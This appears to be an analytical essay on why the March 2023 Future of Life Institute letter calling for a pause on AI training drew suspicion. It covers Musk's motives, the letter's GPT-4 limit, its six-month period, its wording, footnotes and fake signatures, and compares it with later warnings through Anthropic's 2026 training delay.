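The most important evidence against the charge is that Musk had said he feared AI long before he had a company to protect from OpenAI. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before something went wrong. He could not have made up these warnings to slow down GPT-5, and someone with this record would have been likely to sign the letter even without a rival company.

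But Musk's record also shows that someone can both fear AI and want to control it. He put money into safety research in 2015, co-founded OpenAI the same year, tried to take it over in 2017, and founded xAI in 2023. At each stage he seems to have thought that AI was dangerous and would be less so in his hands. A pause at GPT-4 would appeal to someone who believes this, both because it would hold back a risky technology and because it would give him time to catch up. Even Musk would find it hard to say which reason mattered more. Sutskever had worried about this mix of fear and desire for control in 2017, when he told Musk that OpenAI should not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

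Musk's behaviour after 2023 does not clearly show whether he was buying time or was sincerely worried about AI. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and accept liability for certain disasters. The bill would have covered his company xAI. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A purely self-interested competitor would have had little reason to ask for these extra duties, but Musk could afford to comply, and a cynic can point out that they would have burdened OpenAI too.

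xAI, however, did not behave like a laboratory whose owner wanted the industry to slow down. In its counterclaims, OpenAI pointed out that xAI had built what was thought to be the world's largest supercomputer, with 100,000 chips, in three months, and that Musk reportedly planned to expand it tenfold. It also cited a 2024 study of risk management at AI companies that gave xAI zero out of five, the worst score, because it had published almost nothing on the subject. If Musk thought nobody would pause, he may have felt he had to build quickly. But that did not require neglecting safety work, and this neglect is the best reason to doubt that fear of AI was his main concern.

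Musk stood to gain from a pause, given his own timetable as well as OpenAI's. He had incorporated a rival, was hiring for it, and did not mention it when he signed. His motive is less certain. If he was buying time, he must have thought that the letter might work, and the most direct evidence, his post from its first days, suggests that he did not. He could still have wanted to embarrass OpenAI or damage its reputation, and his old quarrel with Altman makes this more plausible than a serious plan to gain six months. Messages that he sent in February and March 2023 might settle the question of motive. The trial made many of the founders' private messages public, but no report of it describes one in which Musk discussed the letter.

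## Which features of the letter invited suspicion

Musk's signature was one of several things that made people doubt the letter. Critics also objected to FLI's choices of training limit, pause length, wording, sources and signing process. FLI missed easy alternatives to some of these choices, but the alternatives to others would have caused different problems.

### The limit at GPT-4

FLI set the limit by naming GPT-4, OpenAI's newest product, which fed the catch-up reading more than anything else in the text. The letter also left the limit undefined. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This vagueness increased the suspicion, because readers who can't tell which models a ban would cover notice only the company it names.

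FLI could have ended the argument about definitions by setting a limit on training compute, such as the 10^25 operations that EU lawmakers later chose. That would hardly have reduced the suspicion, though, because by the estimates FLI relied on, only OpenAI had trained a model that large. To stop Google at the same time as OpenAI, FLI would have needed a limit at the level of Minerva, Google's largest known model. If GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Minerva an eighth of that, the limit would have been about 2.6 × 10^24.

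A limit that low would have required more companies to agree and someone to monitor more training runs. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted in its FAQ how few laboratories its call affected. The small number is an honest reason for setting the limit high, but FLI never gave it as one.

Tegmark replied to Reuters, "This is not about one company." The FAQ describes the request as a pause on "models larger than GPT-4", which sets the limit by size instead of power. OpenAI had also kept the size secret, so the new wording was no easier to apply. FLI's most useful change came before publication, when it cut a mention of GPT-5 from a draft.

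The limit also annoyed people who did not care about OpenAI's rivals. Timnit Gebru thought it ironic that the signers wanted to stop models stronger than GPT-4 but did nothing about GPT-4's many problems, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Any limit set just above an existing product looks like approval of that product. The drafters had also asked for audits and liability that would have covered GPT-4, but those requests came near the end, while the pause was in bold at the top.

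### Six months

In a March 2023 post, Scott Aaronson asked the signers, "Why six months? Why not six weeks or six years?" He also asked how they would ever know that it was safe to start again. He wrote that the number had confused him until a friend in academic AI, who had signed the letter, talked about research papers going out of date. That was the friend's private reason and cannot have been FLI's.

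Commenters under his post disagreed about whether a six-month pause was a token or the start of something much longer. Adam Treat called the moratorium "an unserious proposal" and could not imagine Congress doing anything useful in that time. Henry Kautz considered it wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to last only six months, and predicted years of lost funding for AI research in the United States and Europe while China carried on. Alexis Hunt would have chosen 18 months, to give governments time to write rules while keeping pressure on them to finish. The impression that six months was a token contributed to the empty-gesture reading. Spinellis, who advocated the catch-up reading, also thought the period too short for its stated purpose.

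Yoshua Bengio gave the clearest reason for a pause when he told a press conference, reported by Vice, that governments and other bodies needed time to understand, audit and verify the systems. But neither his reason nor FLI's FAQ explains why the pause should last six months.

FLI was also inconsistent about how long the pause should last. Its FAQ opens by describing it as "for 6 months", but the letter and the April policy brief both left the end open, so a suspicious reader could choose whichever version looked worse.

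The drafters could instead have said what would end the pause. They demanded protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which could have served as a test, but they never said that training could resume once the protocols met it. Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, supported the letter overall but thought this standard seemed hard to meet. A pause that lasted until somebody met it might have gone on for many years, and signers who wanted a short break would probably have stayed away. Aaronson pointed out that followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky could consistently answer his question by saying that six months fell far short of what they wanted but was better than nothing. FLI could have given that answer too, if it was willing to lose the more moderate signers.

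### The wording and the sources

The phrase "digital minds" encouraged the hype reading, and the drafters could have written "AI systems" instead, as they did elsewhere in the letter. The four questions also invited suspicion, though less obviously. Mowshowitz thought the letter confused extinction risk with ordinary product safety. Narayanan told Vice that the questions about lost jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control were "nonsense" and "ridiculous", although he accepted on Twitter that there were valid long-term concerns. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the letter "essentially misdirection". She wanted openness about the data behind language models and laws on where people may use them.

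FLI could have separated the two kinds of risk and made different demands for each. Critics would then have found it harder to claim that the drafters had replaced present harms with science fiction. But combining the risks helped FLI by letting people worried about propaganda and people worried about extinction sign the same letter.

The drafters relied on OpenAI and Microsoft for their main claim about what AI could do and for part of their claim about danger. They wrote that "top AI labs" acknowledged the risks, and the footnote to those words in the Future of Life Institute's text cites an ABC News interview in which Sam Altman said he was "a little bit scared of this" and a *Time* article in which Demis Hassabis urged caution. These citations work badly on a reader like Brian Merchant, who thought Altman's fear was itself advertising, though quoting an opponent's admissions is an ordinary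 way to argue. The drafters could have kept the quotations and added evidence from people who weren't selling AI.

The dispute with the cited researchers was the easiest to avoid. The first footnote lists twelve works, so FLI could have asked the researchers in an afternoon whether they minded being cited. Reuters reported that four experts were concerned about being cited. Bender wrote on Twitter that the harms she and her colleagues had described "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". Tegmark defended the footnote instead of withdrawing it.

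FLI's 5 May 2023 copy of the letter still contains "digital minds", the papers by OpenAI and Microsoft, and the disputed footnote, with a link to FLI's FAQ added underneath. FLI had a fair reason not to rewrite the text, since more than 27,000 people had signed it by then, but a dated note beside the footnote would have been enough.

### Musk's place on the list

FLI listed Musk fourth among the signers, after three computer scientists. If the signers had been sorted by surname, as the works in the letter's first footnote were, the list of 5 May would have begun with the economist Daron Acemoglu and put Musk somewhere in the middle. Newspapers would still have noticed him, but his high position seemed to present him as a leader of the campaign, which greatly strengthened the catch-up reading. His foundation's gifts to FLI made the connection look closer.

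Without Musk, FLI would have lost much of its publicity. It could have kept him and asked anyone who ran or was starting an AI company to say so beside their name, as medical journals ask authors to declare their interests. FLI relied on job titles, and Musk's did not include his start-up.

Tegmark told Reuters on 31 March that the suspicion was "quite hilarious," adding, "I've seen people say, 'Elon Musk is trying to slow down the competition.'" He may not have known that Musk had already founded X.AI, but the press had reported that Musk was recruiting for a rival laboratory. A more careful answer would have admitted Musk's conflict of interest and denied that it had anything to do with the letter's text.

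Musk's signature also caused offence because of how he ran Twitter, an objection that declaring his interests would not have answered. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher cited in the letter, thought it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a warning about propaganda after reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter since he bought it. She added that Twitter's plan to charge for access to its data was holding back her own laboratory's misinformation research.

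### A signature that cost nothing

Signing the letter committed people to nothing, which fed the reading that it was an empty gesture. The best example is Emad Mostaque, who signed without having to change anything at Stability AI, the company he ran. He then wrote on Twitter, "I don't think a six month pause is the best idea", though he liked some things in the letter.

Most signers, such as a professor of molecular evolution, had no training run to stop and so gave up nothing by signing. FLI could have asked more of the heads of AI companies by offering them a conditional pledge, under which their companies would train nothing above the limit for six months provided that OpenAI, Google and a few others did the same. A signer would have given up nothing if the others refused, and the pledge would have shown who was serious about pausing. In its FAQ, FLI expressed hope that all the laboratories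 would make a public commitment, but the letter contained no such pledge for them to sign.

The page *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 signatures for a 2016 open letter against autonomous weapons and 5,218 for a 2018 pledge on the same subject. The pledge may have had less publicity, so the difference proves little, but it fits the common-sense expectation that people sign less readily when a text commits them to something. The pause letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, and an organisation that wanted to show how many people were worried had good reason to make signing easy. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signers from AI companies, did not ask them to promise anything either.

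### False names

FLI planned to release the letter to the press first, but somebody shared it publicly on social media before the embargo ended, while anyone with the link could sign. People impersonating Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun got onto the list of signatories, according to Vice. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell found Altman and Bill Gates at the top of one early version of the list and noted that Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop work.

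Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell that the signatures of Altman and Gates were fake, and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name then appeared again after the embargo, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared the next day. With more than 1,100 names on the list, FLI stopped showing new ones until its checks could catch up. It said it had directly verified the signatures near the top. Reuters confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed.

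In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed the leak and said that people had added some names "incorrectly and maliciously". The leak explains why false names appeared early, but strangers could have added them just as easily on the official day. The main mistake was to publish names before checking them, which was awkward for an organisation that wanted a pause to be "public and verifiable". On its more recent open letters, FLI says that it confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review the names. It also marks signers as verified if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their support in public. FLI could have done the same in March 2023, unless perhaps too many people were signing.

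The false names made people doubt everything else on the page. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it". The names did not support any particular cynical reading, since they had nothing to do with hype or with catching up.

### Three later statements

Other people have since warned about AI without some of these features, which allows a rough test of how much each one mattered.

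The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about extinction, the Statement on AI Risk, on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. David Krueger, who suggested the format, thought a single sentence would attract broader agreement than a long letter, and it did. Altman and Gates, whose names impostors had put on FLI's list in March, signed the statement, as did Aaronson. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signers.

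The statement did not set a limit or a period, mention "digital minds" or include footnotes, but critics still attacked it. Goudarzi quoted Bender's remark that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from practices such as taking data and wasting energy. Goudarzi wondered why the makers of a frightening technology kept improving it, and suggested that the loudest voices might not give the clearest account of what AI could currently do.

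The fullest objection came on the same day from Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that the industry leaders who had signed were in the best position to use AI to gain power and wealth, and that the regulations these leaders proposed would "further cement their power". They also argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was further off, as Lazar and colleagues thought most signers believed, nearer harms should come first. Several company heads say they think the danger is near but expect less careful rivals to carry on if one company stops, a position this argument leaves out. Suspicion is still reasonable, because people who hold that position can sell the technology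 while warning about it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried again on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It calls for a ban on developing such systems, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement sets these conditions instead of a six-month limit, and it names no company's product. FLI counted almost 65,000 signatures in the weeks after its release. Signatories included eight Nobel laureates, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI executives FLI advertised, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, ran none of those four companies, and Musk was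 not among the business leaders it named.

The hype charge came back in a general form, with The Decoder reporting that some people in AI saw such warnings as exaggerated "or even strategic". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter recorded a different objection. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others said that the statement did not explain how anyone would carry out a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of agreement motivate people to work out the details. Neither The Decoder nor the newsletter mentions anyone accusing the signers of trying to slow down a competitor, though the newsletter is a sympathetic source because the Center had organised the 2023 statement.

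Dario Amodei's announcement of 30 November 2026 differed from all of these because his own company had to do the waiting. He said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was meant to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei still did not share FLI's position. He wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and in September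 he had dismissed the 2023 letter as premature, saying that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, according to Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Amodei had also called for a slowdown in September, in the first of his two essays, before Anthropic had delayed anything. He complained there that speaking about risk got his company accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and critics promptly made much the same accusations. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his own newsletter, Karpf noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and the proposed slowdown a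 moat, a barrier that protects a leading company from competitors.

The early reactions to the delay were mostly about its size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considered the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a halt to AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Häggström (2026), who had signed the 2023 letter, scorned a second promise in the essay, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he wrote, "His promise is so lame I can hardly find words for it," and compared it to barely slowing down while driving near a cliff in fog. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence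 by 37 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more impressed, and listed the transfer of researchers from improving models to safety work as another real sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes does not.

It is uncertain how much the delay cost Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that morning, so investors evidently did not think the news was a disaster. They may not have been rewarding the delay, though, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed. Outsiders also have to take Amodei's word that the training run would otherwise have started in November.

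### Suspicions that outlived the features

The table compares the four documents on the points that critics of the 2023 letter cared about.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anthropic's delay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | One company's product | None | Superintelligence | Anthropic's own next model |
| Duration | At least six months | None | Until two conditions hold | At least six weeks |
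| Heads of leading laboratories | None signed | Several signed | None among those FLI advertised | Anthropic's head announced it |
| Cost to signers or announcer | None | None | None | A later start on the next model |
| Main complaints | Hype, catching up, empty gesture | Distraction, leaders protecting their power | Exaggeration, no workable plan | Far too small a step |

The May 2023 statement had no limit at GPT-4 and stopped nobody's work, so critics no longer suspected that signers wanted time to catch up. But they still suspected self-interest. In March they had suspected the followers of holding back the leader, and by the end of May they suspected the leaders of writing rules that would keep followers out. Karpf and Trent brought the same charge against Amodei in 2026. The accusation seems to depend on who is speaking and what they own. It was quietest in October 2025, when neither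 Musk nor the head of a leading laboratory was among the names FLI advertised. If the accusation does depend on the speaker, a better limit would have changed the story critics told about the pause letter, but different famous signers might have done more to prevent it.

Bender also made the charge of hype against a later one-sentence statement that mentioned neither "digital minds" nor a Microsoft paper. More careful wording in March would probably have won over some moderate critics, but it would not have won her over. The complaint about misused citations did not recur, since neither of the later joint statements cited any research.

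Critics who saw the letter as an empty gesture also changed their objections. They objected to the May statement because its signers kept building AI, and to the Statement on Superintelligence because it lacked a plan. When a company finally accepted a delay of its own, they complained that the delay was too short. Accepting the delay does seem to have earned Amodei some credit for sincerity, at least from people who already shared his fears. It does little to persuade critics who object to companies making the decision at all. The *Stochastic Parrots* response to the letter had rejected the idea of a preordained race in which "our only choice is how fast to run", as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported in 2023.

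These comparisons can't show which feature caused which suspicion. The letter had seven doubtful features: the limit, the length, the wording, the sources, Musk's place on the list, the lack of any cost and the open form. These could be present or absent in 128 combinations, and we have seen only four documents, which also differ in many other ways. The limit, the period, the wording, the footnotes and the most powerful signers all changed between March and May 2023, so nobody can say which change turned suspicion from the followers to the leaders. Bender and Narayanan criticised both documents, and their view of the first may have affected how they read the second. AI was also far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, which makes a warning sound less like hype whatever its wording.

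Researchers could test each feature separately by showing randomly chosen readers versions of the letter that differ in one respect, such as Musk's name or the words "digital minds", and asking what they think the signers wanted. Hoes and Gilardi varied headlines in a similar way. The results would tell us more about ordinary readers than about people like Bender and Spinellis, who had strong views about the industry before they saw the letter.
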